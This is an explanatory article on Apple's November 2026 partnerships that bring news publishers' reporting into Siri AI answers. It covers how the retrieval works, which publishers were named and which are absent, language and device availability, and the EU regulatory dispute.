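# The news publishers in Apple's Siri AI program of November 2026

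## What Siri AI is and what Apple announced

Siri AI is the conversational version of Siri, the assistant built into Apple's phones, computers, watches and headsets. Apple introduced it in June 2026 and released it as a public beta in September. On 30 November 2026, Apple announced commercial partnerships with news publishers, including the Associated Press, the BBC, Canadian newspapers and local newsrooms in the United States. The partnerships bring the publishers' past and current reporting into Siri AI's answers. Siri AI had already been using the web to answer questions about current events for eleven weeks, and the partnerships added contracts between Apple and some of the outlets. Apple has not published those contracts, and its announcement is only a few paragraphs long, so anyone assessing the program has to distinguish Apple's written statements from others' inferences.

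### From Siri to Siri AI

The older Siri handled short requests. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* from that period suggested using it to check a fact, do a calculation or translate a phrase. If Siri displayed a web link, the user could tap it to read more in the browser.

Apple presented the replacement on 8 June 2026 at its annual developer conference. In the press release, Apple (2026) described an assistant that can search a user's messages, emails and photos ("personal context understanding"), answer questions about what is on the screen ("onscreen awareness"), and fetch current information from the web ("broad world knowledge"). Users can ask follow-up questions, and a separate app keeps their past conversations. MacRumors' guide *Siri* describes the new version as more like the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude than the original Siri.

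Apple first previewed a more personal Siri in 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026), and eWeek's *WWDC26* (2026) describes repeated delays and growing pressure to catch up with rivals. Apple says Siri AI was released to the public on 14 September 2026, the day iOS 27 came out, and that further languages followed on 26 October. At the end of November, Apple still called Siri AI a beta.

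Siri AI runs on Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI models and features on its devices and servers. Press accounts, including one by PPC Land (2026), a trade publication for online marketers, often describe it as running on Gemini, Google's family of models. Apple (2026) wrote in a second June release that it had custom-built its latest models "in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models", but Google's exact role is less clear. In a research post, Apple lists five models, two that run on the device and three that run on servers, and says the most capable one uses Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, calling that model's quality "similar" to that of Google's frontier Gemini models. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available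 on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Gemini models in training its own. Apple's description of the collaboration is compatible with that report, but also with other arrangements, such as starting from a Gemini model and modifying it. Apple did not mention Google when it announced the news partnerships.

### How a news question becomes an answer

A broad world knowledge response is Apple's term for a Siri AI answer about the world at large, as opposed to one about the user's own data or apps. Apple's examples in June were the time and place of the next solar eclipse and the date of a musician's local concert. The category also includes news, and Apple is adding its partners' reporting to broad world knowledge responses.

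When someone asks an iPhone who won yesterday's by-election and why turnout fell, the system first has to recognise the type of question and choose a model to handle it. Apple has documented this step in outline. A component called the system orchestrator links the assistant to the device's search index and to the tools that act inside apps. Subramanya described the aim as matching each request to the model that gives the best response with the least delay. Apple has not identified the model that writes answers about the news. It is probably one of the server models, since Apple lists Siri AI among the features that have daily usage limits because they rely on those models.

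No model can know the result of yesterday's vote from its training, so the system has to look it up. Apple says in its privacy notice for Apple Intelligence, dated 14 September, that the software can search the web through Search, the company's own search service, and gives a question to Siri about current events as an example. Apple's *Search & Privacy* notice, dated 26 October, adds that Apple may receive and store all or part of the request, without linking it to the user's account. Apple has not documented how the spoken question is turned into a search. In most systems of this kind, a model rewrites the question as one or more short queries ("by-election result", "by-election turnout"), and Siri AI may well work the same way.

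The search covers pages that Applebot, Apple's web crawler, has visited and copied. In its guide to the crawler, Apple lists the factors that may affect ranking: how users have engaged with earlier results, how well a page matches the search terms, how many good links point to it, the user's approximate location, and the page's design. Apple assigns them no fixed weights. Location might favour a local paper on the by-election, but this is a guess, and the other factors may also affect the ranking. Apple has published nothing on whether a partner's article ranks above a competitor's.

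Apple has also not disclosed whether it gets partners' articles through Applebot, the crawler it uses for other publishers, or through a direct feed. Under the crawler's ordinary rules, a publisher can mark a page as paywalled, and Apple will then leave its text out of AI answers, though the page can still appear in search results. Apple also states that Applebot does not crawl sites that require a login or sit behind a paywall. A contract could therefore give Apple access to subscriber-only articles that the crawler skips, and these might be the most valuable thing that a newspaper that depends on subscriptions can offer Apple. This is an inference, and Apple has not confirmed that any agreement works this way.

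Next, a model writes the answer. According to Apple's guide to the crawler, AI models may use crawled pages as "additional context and up-to-date content" when generating output. PPC Land identifies this as retrieval-augmented generation, which fits Apple's description. In this standard design, software adds passages from the pages it has found to the model's input, alongside the question, and the model composes its reply from them. Apple's guide does not specify how many articles the model receives, whether it receives them whole or in extracts, or how it handles disagreements between outlets.

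The answer then appears with links to pages that the system used. These links predate the partnerships. According to Search Engine Roundtable, a site that covers search engines, Apple added a passage to its crawler guide in June 2026 saying that broad world knowledge answers "may include links" to the sites behind them. In November, Apple dropped the "may" and wrote that responses include links to the sources referenced. Apple has not said whether links appear next to the sentences they support.

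Apple's Search notice also allows the company to share aggregated, non-personal data with publishers about the websites used in its responses. Users do not see this data. Any payment based on use would require some count of this kind.

### Retrieval and training

The by-election example involves only retrieval, in which the system looks up articles when someone asks a question and uses them to write the answer. Training happens earlier. Developers run very large quantities of text through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that text well. An article's influence is spread across the parameters, and the finished model has no copy labeled with the newspaper's name that it could retrieve or link to.

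Retrieval and training affect publishers differently. A retrieved article can carry a link, and Apple can count how often the system uses it. If the publisher withdraws permission, the system can stop using the article the next day. None of this is straightforward with training, where removing an article's influence generally means retraining the model without it. Retrieval also lets Apple use new stories as soon as they are indexed, whereas a model that finished training in the spring includes nothing published since.

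Apple gives website owners separate controls for AI training and AI answers. To refuse training, a publisher adds a rule against "Applebot-Extended" to robots.txt, the file in which a site leaves instructions for crawlers. The rule governs only what Apple may do with pages that Applebot has already collected; Applebot-Extended does not visit pages. To stay out of AI answers, the publisher puts a "nosnippet" tag on the page, which also reduces the page's entry in Apple's search results to a bare title. A newspaper can refuse training and still appear in Siri AI's answers, or do the reverse. It could make either choice before Apple offered anyone a contract.

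Apple added the passage on answers to its Applebot guide in June, as it unveiled Siri AI. The guide's statement about training on crawled pages was older, although PPC Land reported that month that it was new. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Updates Applebot Docs* quotes the same sentence from an earlier version of the guide, published about a year after Apple introduced Applebot-Extended.

Apple has trained models on material licensed from publishers before. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI models, quotes a 2024 paper in which Apple's researchers listed "data we have licensed from publishers" among their training material. In its research post on the current models, Apple also mentions data it licensed or bought from unnamed third parties. This raises the question of whether the November agreements cover training as well.

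The wording of the announcement suggests retrieval rather than model training. Apple wrote of integrating reporting into responses and of letting Siri AI "reference" news sources. The German technology blogger alexolma (2026) drew the same conclusion on the day of the announcement, in *Apple partners with news organisations to expand access to news content*, and found no sign in the text of model training or a revenue share. "Real-time" reporting makes sense only as retrieval. "Past" reporting is more ambiguous, because an archive is as useful for training as for retrieval. Apple neither claimed nor disclaimed training rights in the announcement.

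### From the August talks to the November announcement

Apple had already dealt with news publishers, chiefly through Apple News+, the subscription service it has run with them since 2019. MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content* (12 August 2026) recounts that some publishers disliked the terms and left. It also relays a Wall Street Journal report that Apple was negotiating with publishers over content for Siri AI. Engadget's *Apple is reportedly turning to publishers for help with Siri AI* adds that Apple had approached media companies "in recent months" with proposals for multi-year deals, so the first approaches came around the time of the June unveiling. The Journal did not identify the publishers.

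Apple released Siri AI in September and added languages in October, but did not make the publisher partnerships public until 30 November. In that day's press release, which WebWire republished in full, Apple said that past and real-time reporting from selected publications around the world "will be integrated" into Siri AI's broad world knowledge responses. It named a first group of publishers and promised more.

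Apple did not define "past", which could mean last month's stories or a century of archives. It also did not say how soon after publication a "real-time" story becomes available to the assistant. It gave no start dates for individual publishers, and because it used the future tense, it is unclear whether any of the reporting was available that day. At least one partner was more definite. The Associated Press published *AP news is now available through Siri AI*, also on 30 November.

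The only reference to money in Apple's text is the word "commercial". Telecompaper's *Apple signs up news publishers to support Siri AI responses* describes the partnerships as compensating news sources for their journalism, a natural reading of "commercial", but notes that the companies disclosed no financial details.

Apple also wrote that the partnerships help to make answers "even more timely and accurate", but it gave no accuracy figures from before or after them. The closest data it has published are the model evaluations in its research post, in which human graders judged truthfulness along with qualities such as presentation. They preferred the main server model's response on 64.7 percent of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor's on 8.7 percent. The evaluations did not compare news answers with and without partners' articles, so they cannot support the claim about the partnerships.

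Some coverage emphasized the source links. The one-line summary of CNA's *Apple taps news publishers to power responses from Siri AI* (2026), a Reuters story, covers only the links, and a reader could easily have thought the publishers had just won them. But Apple had already described such links in June, for any website its crawler could read.

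## Which publishers joined

Apple named 21 publishers in its announcement of 30 November. Twelve are American, three are British, three are Canadian, and Australia, New Zealand and South Korea have one each.

| Country | Publisher | Type | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Associated Press (AP) | News agency | Sells its reporting to other media and to technology companies |
| | The Atlantic | Magazine | Politics, culture and ideas |
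| | Axios | Digital outlet | Short news items and newsletters |
| | CNN | Broadcaster | Cable news channel and website |
| | Condé Nast | Magazine group | Publisher of Vogue and The New Yorker |
| | Hearst | Magazine group | Also owns newspapers and television stations |
| | Los Angeles Times | Newspaper | Metropolitan daily |
| | Newsmax | Broadcaster | Conservative cable channel and website |
| | People Inc. | Magazine group | Publisher of People |
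| | Sports Illustrated | Magazine | Sport |
| | USA TODAY Co. | Newspaper group | Formerly Gannett; national and local papers |
| | The Washington Post | Newspaper | Daily with national coverage |
| Britain | BBC | Broadcaster | Public |
| | The Guardian | Newspaper | National daily |
| | The Telegraph | Newspaper | National daily |
| Canada | The Globe and Mail | Newspaper | National daily |
| | Postmedia | Newspaper group | National Post and many city papers |
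| | Toronto Star | Newspaper | Metropolitan daily |
| Australia | Australian Broadcasting Corporation | Broadcaster | Public; unrelated to the American network ABC |
| New Zealand | RNZ (Radio New Zealand) | Broadcaster | Public |
| South Korea | The Chosun Daily | Newspaper | National daily |

Press counts differ slightly. Welch (2026), in *Apple Partners With CNN, Associated Press on Siri AI Push*, counted "at least 21" outlets and organizations. Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* gives more than 20. The headline of *"시리야, 오늘 뉴스 뭐야?"…애플, 언론사 25곳과 손잡았다* (2026), from the South Korean business daily Edaily, gives 25. Edaily probably counted the four local newspapers that Apple listed under USA TODAY Co. separately, since adding four to 21 makes 25.

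Welch's "at least" matters because the list is incomplete. Apple wrote that the program begins with "publishers such as" the 21, "and many more, with additional publishers to come". Read literally, this means Apple had already signed partners it did not name and would sign others later. "Many more" comes directly after the local papers of USA TODAY Co., so Apple may have partly meant further titles inside the groups. But a semicolon separates the phrase from those papers, which makes it an item in the list of publishers. Apple did not say how many partners it left out or why.

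Some partners have confirmed their participation themselves. The Associated Press published a release. Inquisitr's *Apple brings CNN, BBC and AP journalism into Siri AI* (2026), which the site produced with AI tools, links to announcements by the BBC and USA TODAY Co. and quotes a CNN spokesperson on the network's agreement. All four partners are on Apple's list.

Apple also promised to sign "additional global and regional publishers" as Siri AI reaches more users, so that answers can include locally relevant news. *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers* (Scire, 2026) reports that Apple expects to do this in the near future, but Apple's text gives no date for it.

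Readers in different countries could easily get different ideas of who had joined. The Reuters story that the Deccan Chronicle ran in India opens with eight of the publishers, six American and two British. *Apple partners with Canadian publications for Siri AI responses* (2026), from the technology site MobileSyrup, leads with the Canadian publishers. The summary of KMUG's *Apple, 파트너십을 통해 Siri AI가 응답에 활용할 수 있는 뉴스 콘텐츠의 범위* (2026), on a Korean site for Apple users, lists the Korean partner before the AP and the BBC.

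The Korean partner, "The Chosun Daily", could be either of two things. It is the English name of the Chosun Ilbo, a conservative newspaper founded in 1920, and also the name under which the paper publishes its English-language news. Apple did not specify which it meant, but it probably meant the paper as a whole, because KMUG uses the newspaper's Korean name, 조선일보, and the Korean-language edition is more useful for an assistant that answers in Korean.

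### What a group name covers

Sixteen of the 21 names refer to a single outlet or brand. The other five (Condé Nast, Hearst, People Inc., Postmedia and USA TODAY Co.) are companies that publish many titles. Apple gave examples of the titles only for USA TODAY Co. The main titles of the other four are these:

| Group | Main titles |
|---|---|
| Condé Nast | The New Yorker, Vogue, Vanity Fair, Wired, GQ, Glamour, Ars Technica, Architectural Digest, Bon Appétit |
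| Hearst | Magazines: Cosmopolitan, Esquire, Good Housekeeping, Harper's Bazaar, Men's Health, Popular Mechanics. Newspapers: Houston Chronicle, San Francisco Chronicle, San Antonio Express-News, Times Union (Albany) |
| People Inc. | People, Entertainment Weekly, Better Homes & Gardens, Real Simple, Food & Wine, Travel + Leisure, Serious Eats, The Spruce, Investopedia |
| Postmedia | National Post, Financial Post, Toronto Sun, Vancouver Sun, Calgary Herald, Edmonton Journal, Ottawa Citizen, Montreal Gazette |

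No source confirms that all of these titles take part. The simplest reading of a partner list is that each company named has joined as a whole. That may well be right, but it could be wrong in several ways.

Apple named only "Hearst", which runs its magazines, newspapers and television stations as separate businesses and may have kept some of them out of the contract. Hearst's 2024 agreement with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, covered both magazines and newspapers. That shows Hearst is willing to license the two together, but it isn't evidence of what Hearst agreed with Apple.

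A group also cannot license articles it has no right to resell. Other companies publish some foreign editions of Vogue under licence from Condé Nast, and the terms of those licences determine whether Condé Nast could offer Apple the articles in those editions. Postmedia's newspapers print news agency stories alongside their own, and the right to print an agency's story does not normally include the right to resell it to a technology company.

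Apple referred to "reporting" and "news content", but much of what People Inc. publishes is neither. Serious Eats has recipes, The Spruce has advice on homes and gardens, and Investopedia explains financial terms. Apple has not said whether the partnership includes this material. It could be valuable to Apple, since Siri AI users presumably ask about subjects like cooking at least as often as they ask about the news.

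Apple had shown interest in two of these companies by 2023. MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Partner With Major Publishers to Train AI* (2023) relays a New York Times report that Apple had approached Condé Nast, NBC News and IAC, a holding company whose publications included People, Real Simple and Better Homes & Gardens. IAC's publishing business, then called Dotdash Meredith, was renamed People Inc. in 2025. Those talks were about training AI models, so they don't show which titles the 2026 agreements cover or what Apple may do with them.

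The program's size depends heavily on whether the five groups contribute all their titles or only their flagships. USA TODAY Co. alone has more than 200 newsrooms, and Postmedia has published well over a hundred newspapers and websites. If every title takes part, the groups supply several hundred publications, far more than the sixteen single outlets. The program is much smaller and much less local if only the flagships do.

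For some of the single titles Apple named, it is unclear whether their owners' other publications are also included. Apple named the Toronto Star but not its parent company, Torstar. It also named Sports Illustrated, which Authentic Brands Group owns. In 2024, Authentic handed the publishing of the magazine to Minute Media, which has other sports sites. Apple's wording did not cover the sister publications in either case.

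### The Canadian partners

Canada has three publishers in the program, as many as Britain. All three are newspaper publishers, and together they produce most of Canada's large English-language dailies.

The Globe and Mail, founded in 1844, is a national newspaper based in Toronto with a strong business section. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, owns it and is also the controlling shareholder of Thomson Reuters, the parent of the Reuters news agency. Apple did not name Reuters, and common ownership alone would not give Apple rights to the agency's reports under the Globe's agreement.

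The Toronto Star covers national politics but focuses on Toronto and the surrounding region. NordStar Capital, a private company, bought the Star's parent company, Torstar, in 2020. Jordan Bitove, one of NordStar's two founders, took sole control after the partners fell out in 2022. Torstar also owns regional dailies, including The Hamilton Spectator and the Waterloo Region Record, which would cover local news such as a council vote in Hamilton or a strike in Kitchener. Apple named only the Star among Torstar's papers, so the regional dailies' participation is unconfirmed.

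Postmedia has the widest geographical reach of the three. It was formed in 2010 around the newspapers of the bankrupt Canwest group, bought the rival Sun chain's English-language papers in 2015, and added the main dailies of Nova Scotia and Newfoundland in 2024. It has owned both big local dailies in Vancouver, Calgary, Edmonton and Ottawa. If its agreement covers all its papers, Siri AI can draw on partner newsrooms from Vancouver to St. John's. The American hedge fund Chatham Asset Management holds most of Postmedia's shares, but the company's share structure limits foreign holders to just under half of the votes.

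Even if the program included all of Postmedia's newspapers, it would have gaps in Canada. The Winnipeg Free Press, Manitoba's largest newspaper, is independent of all three publishers, and Apple did not name it or any Canadian broadcaster, public or private.

Canada's public broadcaster is the more surprising omission, because Apple listed its counterparts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. CBC/Radio-Canada broadcasts and publishes nationwide in English (as CBC) and French (as Radio-Canada), and the announcement includes neither name.

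Apple named no French-language Canadian outlet. Its list omits Le Devoir, Le Journal de Montréal and La Presse, a digital newspaper in Montreal run by a nonprofit trust. Postmedia's Montreal Gazette covers Quebec, but in English. A person in Quebec City who asks Siri AI in French about provincial politics might therefore get an answer that uses no French reporting from a named partner, or one that relies on translated English reporting. The "many more" publishers Apple did not name could include one from Quebec.

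The Canadian Press, the national news agency, is also missing from the list. Torstar and The Globe and Mail are among its owners, and Canadian newspapers print many of its stories, so some of its reporting appears on partners' websites. This again raises the question of whether Siri AI may use agency copy under the partners' contracts. The answer would matter more in Canada than in most countries because smaller papers there depend on the agency for news from Ottawa and the provincial capitals.

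### Local newsrooms in the United States

USA TODAY Co., which was called Gannett until late 2025, is the largest newspaper chain in the United States. It publishes USA TODAY, a national daily, and owns local papers in most parts of the country. Apple named four of the local papers: The Arizona Republic in Phoenix, The Detroit News, The Indianapolis Star and The Tennessean in Nashville.

USA TODAY Co. is the only one of these groups to have said how much of it takes part. According to Inquisitr, the company announced that its participation combines USA TODAY's coverage with local journalism from more than 200 newsrooms across the country, and that Siri AI can draw on this work when users ask about their hometowns. This is good evidence that the agreement goes well beyond the four papers, but it does not quite show that every newsroom contributes on the same terms, or that Siri AI could already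 use all of them on 30 November. The figure also covers only American newsrooms, so it does not include Newsquest, the British local newspaper publisher that Gannett bought in 1999.

The four named papers are not typical of the 200. Each serves a large city and has reporters who cover a state government, a major court or a professional sports team. Many of the chain's other papers have only a few journalists and serve small cities, and some print much material from elsewhere in the network. The number of newsrooms therefore indicates geographical spread, but is a poor measure of how much original local reporting Siri AI gains.

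Because of a change in ownership, a single contract may supply both of Detroit's daily newspapers. MediaNews Group owned The Detroit News from 2005, while Gannett owned its rival, the Detroit Free Press. Apple now lists the News as part of USA TODAY Co., and the company's count of newsrooms presumably includes the Free Press as well.

Hearst could add a second large body of local reporting to Apple's program, but no source confirms that any Hearst newspaper takes part. Hearst owns the Houston Chronicle and the San Francisco Chronicle, which are among the biggest metropolitan papers in the country. It also owns the San Antonio Express-News, and in 2025 it bought The Dallas Morning News and the Austin American-Statesman, so it now owns the main daily in four large Texas cities.

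Apple named none of the other big chains. McClatchy publishes the Miami Herald and The Sacramento Bee and is owned by Chatham Asset Management, the hedge fund that also backs Postmedia. Lee Enterprises publishes dailies across the Midwest and the West. Alden Global Capital, an investment firm, controls MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing, which publishes the Chicago Tribune. Advance Local runs local news sites in states such as Alabama, New Jersey and Oregon. It is a sister company of Condé Nast, but Apple's agreement with Condé Nast does not necessarily cover it. Apple also did not name Nexstar, Sinclair or Gray, the main owners of local television stations.

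Some single-title partners also report local news. The Los Angeles Times and The Washington Post cover their own regions, Axios produces newsletters for individual cities, and the AP has reporters in state capitals. But Apple named no independent small-town paper or nonprofit local newsroom. In *Siri AI Is Getting Better at the News*, Voorhees welcomed the program as a user but worried about it as a small publisher, because he thinks such deals are reserved for the largest publications and may further reduce visits to websites. The list of named partners supports his point about size. Small newsrooms appear able to join, but so far only through a large owner.

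### Public broadcasters and partisan outlets

Three of the 21 are public broadcasters with a duty to be impartial: the BBC, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and RNZ. British households pay for most of the BBC's domestic services through a licence fee, and the Australian and New Zealand governments fund the other two. The broadcasters' websites are largely free to read in their home countries, so Apple's crawler could probably reach most of their current stories without a contract. Apple named no other partners in Australia or New Zealand, so commercial publishers there, such as The Sydney Morning Herald and The New Zealand Herald, are not on the list. The two American public networks, NPR and PBS, are also absent.

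Newsmax, at the other end of the range, is a conservative American cable channel that competes with Fox News. In 2025 it agreed to pay $67 million to settle a defamation suit by the voting-machine maker Dominion Voting Systems over claims that Dominion had rigged the 2020 presidential election. A Delaware judge had already ruled that the claims were false. This record casts some doubt on Apple's statement that the partnerships help make answers more accurate.

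Several other partners have political leanings, though more ordinary ones. The Telegraph, the National Post and the Chosun Ilbo are conservative papers, while The Guardian and the Toronto Star lean left. The AP describes its own reporting as nonpartisan. Apple gave no criteria for choosing publishers. It may have wanted a politically balanced list, or it may have signed those that accepted its terms. It may also have relied on existing business ties, since Voorhees notes that many of the partners were already available in Apple News.

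The effect of this mix of publishers on users depends on how Siri AI chooses between partners that disagree. The effect on other answers would be small if Siri AI draws on Newsmax mainly when someone asks what Newsmax reported, but it could be serious if Siri AI treats all partners as equally reliable on a disputed election. Apple has disclosed nothing that would distinguish the two cases.

### Publishers that Apple did not name

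The New York Times is the most prominent publisher missing from the program. There is no public evidence that Apple made the Times an offer or that the Times refused one. The Times withdrew its articles from Apple News in 2020, and it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles, as Inquisitr notes. But it agreed in 2025 to let Amazon use its journalism for AI, so it does not oppose all licensing, and several of Apple's partners are also in court against AI companies.

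Other large organizations missing from the list include:

- **News agencies:** Reuters, Bloomberg and Agence France-Presse.
- **American newspapers and broadcasters:** The Wall Street Journal, The Boston Globe, NBC News, CBS News, ABC News and Fox News.
- **British outlets:** the Financial Times, The Economist, The Times, the Daily Mail and Sky News.

Apple also named no publisher from continental Europe, Latin America, Africa or Japan, although Siri AI works in French, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish.

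According to a 2023 report relayed by MacRumors, Apple approached NBC News, Condé Nast and IAC. Condé Nast and IAC are represented on the 2026 list. NBC News is the only absent publisher that Apple is known to have approached. It may have declined, the talks may have lapsed, or it may be among the partners Apple did not name. Apple's approach came nearly three years before the announcement and was for a different use of the articles.

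Editor and Publisher's summary says Apple "offered a partnership" to more than 20 organizations. That number closely matches Apple's list of partners, so Editor and Publisher probably had not seen a list of offers that included the ones publishers rejected. No list of the publishers Apple approached is public.

A user cannot identify the partners from the links in Siri AI's answers, because Siri AI can use ordinary web pages without a partnership. When Scire asked for news around Boston on the day of the announcement, Siri AI linked to the homepages of The Boston Globe and the city's CBS and NBC stations, none of which Apple had named. Boston's ABC station, WCVB, belongs to Hearst and may be covered by Hearst's agreement, but Scire did not report a link to it.

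## Where partner reporting can appear: languages, countries and devices

Partners' reporting can reach only people who can use Siri AI. Apple's release of 30 November ends with a list of conditions for using the assistant, none of them specific to the news partnerships. Apple requires a device that supports Apple Intelligence, version 27.2 or later of its operating system, and one of six languages. It also bars children under 13 and most devices in the European Union.

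Apple published no table of the countries and languages in which each partner's reporting appears. The Associated Press release has only a general notice that Siri AI "may not be available in all regions, languages and devices". The conditions on Siri AI's availability rule out some places, but they don't show that every partner's reporting appears everywhere else.

### Languages and software versions

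The six languages are English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Siri AI worked only in English until version 27.2, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Siri AI*, an article on a German site about Apple. Apple released 27.2 on all its platforms on 26 October, according to Washenko (2026) in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*. The earlier iOS 27.1 shipped with the iPhone Duo, Apple's folding phone. Version 27.2 put the Duo and the other iPhones back on the same version, according to Van Genabith (2026) in *iOS 27.2 ist da*.

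An iPhone still on the September software can run Siri AI in English, but that software is older than 27.2, the version in Apple's November release. It is unclear whether such a phone receives partners' reporting. Apple could probably supply the reporting without an update, since the search for articles happens on servers, but it has committed to doing so only for 27.2 and later.

The device and Siri must also be set to the same language, so an iPhone set to German with Siri set to English does not meet Apple's requirements.

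In *Siri AI Adds Languages*, Tsai (2026) quotes Apple's promise to add traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year. Apple Intelligence's other features already support 16 languages, so six would still lack Siri AI: Danish, Dutch, German, Italian, Swedish and simplified Chinese. The first five are official languages of EU countries, where Siri AI does not run on iPhones. That may be why Apple left them until later, though German speakers in Switzerland, outside the EU, also have to wait.

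Availability can change quickly because Siri AI is still a beta and Apple's usage terms allow the company to suspend or remove any Apple Intelligence feature without notice.

### Devices

Apple's support pages list the models that can run Apple Intelligence:

| Device | Models that qualify |
|---|---|
| iPhone | iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, iPhone 16 models and later, iPhone Air, iPhone Duo |
| iPad | iPad mini with the A17 Pro or A20 Pro chip, other iPads with an M1 chip or later |
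| Mac | Macs with an M1 chip or later, MacBook Neo |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, and SE 3, if paired with a qualifying iPhone |
| Vision Pro | All models |

The oldest iPhones that can run Siri AI date from 2023, but not every model from that year can. The standard iPhone 15 can install iOS 27 but keeps the old Siri, according to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*. TechRepublic's *Siri AI Supported Devices* cites an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Anurag Rana that more than half of iPhones do not support Apple Intelligence. The article appeared around the time of the June unveiling, and sales of new phones have presumably lowered the share since. Even so, a large part of the partners' audience probably owns an iPhone that cannot run Siri AI.

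Apple's documents are not quite consistent about Portuguese on its Vision Pro headset. The November release lists visionOS 27.2 among the systems on which Siri AI works in six languages, including Portuguese. But the support page doesn't list Portuguese among the languages for Apple Intelligence on the headset. Apple may have added it with 27.2 and not updated the page.

The release does not mention Apple TV or HomeView, a home device that Apple put on sale on 13 November. Apple TV almost certainly lacks Siri AI, because Apple named its five other systems but left out tvOS, which also reached version 27.2 (Levytam, 2026, *iOS 27.2 Release Notes*). The support page mentions Apple TV and the HomePod speaker only as hubs that connect household accessories.

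It is less clear whether HomeView runs Siri AI. The support page covers an iPad mini that Apple unveiled in late October but not HomeView, so Apple may have last revised the page before HomeView went on sale. The November release came out after HomeView went on sale but does not mention it. A reader might expect Apple to mention a new product that could deliver the news, so the omission is weak evidence that HomeView does not run Siri AI.

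### Age and usage limits

Users under 13 cannot use Siri AI. Apple's usage terms allow age restrictions to differ by region, so the minimum age could be higher in some countries, but Apple has not listed any.

It is unclear whether Apple already limits daily use of Siri AI. The November release describes Siri AI as subject to daily limits, but Apple's support page on usage limits says the company will introduce them "in the future". Either the page is out of date or Apple has announced limits that it does not yet enforce. Apple has published no figures for the limits. A user who reaches one must wait for a "time out period" to pass.

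Apple intends to sell wider access, and 9to5Mac reports that most plans of iCloud+, Apple's paid storage subscription, will include it. Limits may also depend on how complex a request is. A news question that requires a search and several articles might use more of the allowance than a request to set a timer, though Apple has not explained how it measures use.

### The European Union exception

Siri AI is unavailable in the EU on the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch. The November release does not extend this exclusion to the Mac or Vision Pro, and in June Apple promised EU users Siri AI on macOS 27 and visionOS 27 (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). The watch is excluded because Siri AI on a watch needs a paired iPhone that also has it.

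The dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. The European Commission, which enforces the law, has designated iOS and iPadOS as platforms under it, but not macOS or visionOS. This probably explains why Apple treats the Mac and the headset differently.

Apple argues that launching Siri AI on EU iPhones would require it to give every competing assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their other apps. It says that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords or alter files, and that the Commission's reading of the law leaves out the necessary protections. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in the intermediary over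 18 months. Apple says the Commission rejected this and all its other proposals.

The next day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He described the 18-month plan as a request for an exemption and said that, during that time, no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users.

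Both sides describe the same 18 months, in which Apple wanted to launch first and open up to rivals gradually, while the Commission wanted equal access from the start. Regnier is right that the law does not ban Siri AI, but that does not answer Apple's objection that the access required at launch would be unsafe. Settling that question would require knowing exactly what access the Commission would accept and with what safeguards, and neither statement includes those details. The Commission later published a page of questions and answers, and Lefebvre (2026) found in *Siri AI en Europe* that it differed considerably from Apple's version.

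The tone has since softened. In early June Apple complained of regulators' "refusal to engage constructively". On 30 June Apple's Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, held a video call (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). By October Apple said it was "working constructively with the EU", but it still gave no date.

### Mainland China

In mainland China, the restriction covers all of Apple Intelligence, which Apple says does not work on supported devices bought there. On a device bought elsewhere, it stops working only if the user is in mainland China and has an Apple Account registered there. A visitor from Canada with a Canadian phone and account might therefore keep Siri AI in Shanghai.

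eWeek's *Siri AI Lands in the watchOS 27 Public Beta* says that Chinese regulators reportedly approved Apple Intelligence in July, with support from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu. The approved version does not include Siri AI. Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, is also missing from the languages Apple has scheduled.

### The languages partners publish in

Siri AI works in six languages, but 20 of the 21 named partners publish mainly in English. The exception is The Chosun Daily, if Apple meant the whole newspaper by that name. The paper prints in Korean and has also run online editions in English, Japanese and Chinese.

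Several of the English-language partners have services in other languages, which narrows the gap:

| Siri AI language | Named partners publishing mainly in it | Examples of other partner services in it |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | The Chosun Daily's English edition |
| French | None | BBC Afrique |
| Japanese | None | BBC News Japan, the Chosun Ilbo's Japanese edition |
| Korean | The Chosun Daily | BBC News Korean |
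| Portuguese | None | BBC News Brasil |
| Spanish | None | BBC News Mundo, CNN en Español, the AP's Spanish service |

Apple has not said whether the agreements include any of these services. If the BBC's agreement does, it alone could supply reporting in all six languages.

Siri AI might also translate partners' work, since language models can read an English article and write an answer in Spanish, but Apple has not said whether it does. Even if it does, the link would lead to a page in English. Translation also cannot fill gaps in partners' coverage. The Los Angeles Times may report on a Mexican presidential election, but it will not cover a mayor's race in Guadalajara as a local paper would.

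### Four cases

Someone in Toronto who is at least 13, for example, can use Siri AI on an iPhone 15 Pro or later that has version 27.2 and is set to English. Apple's plan to add partner reporting applies there, but a question about the city council may not bring up the Toronto Star, because Siri AI can also answer from ordinary web pages. News licences sometimes apply only in certain countries, and Apple has not said whether these do. The Canadian publishers' reporting will very probably be available in Canada, but it is less certain that someone in Toronto will get everything the BBC or Hearst supplies.

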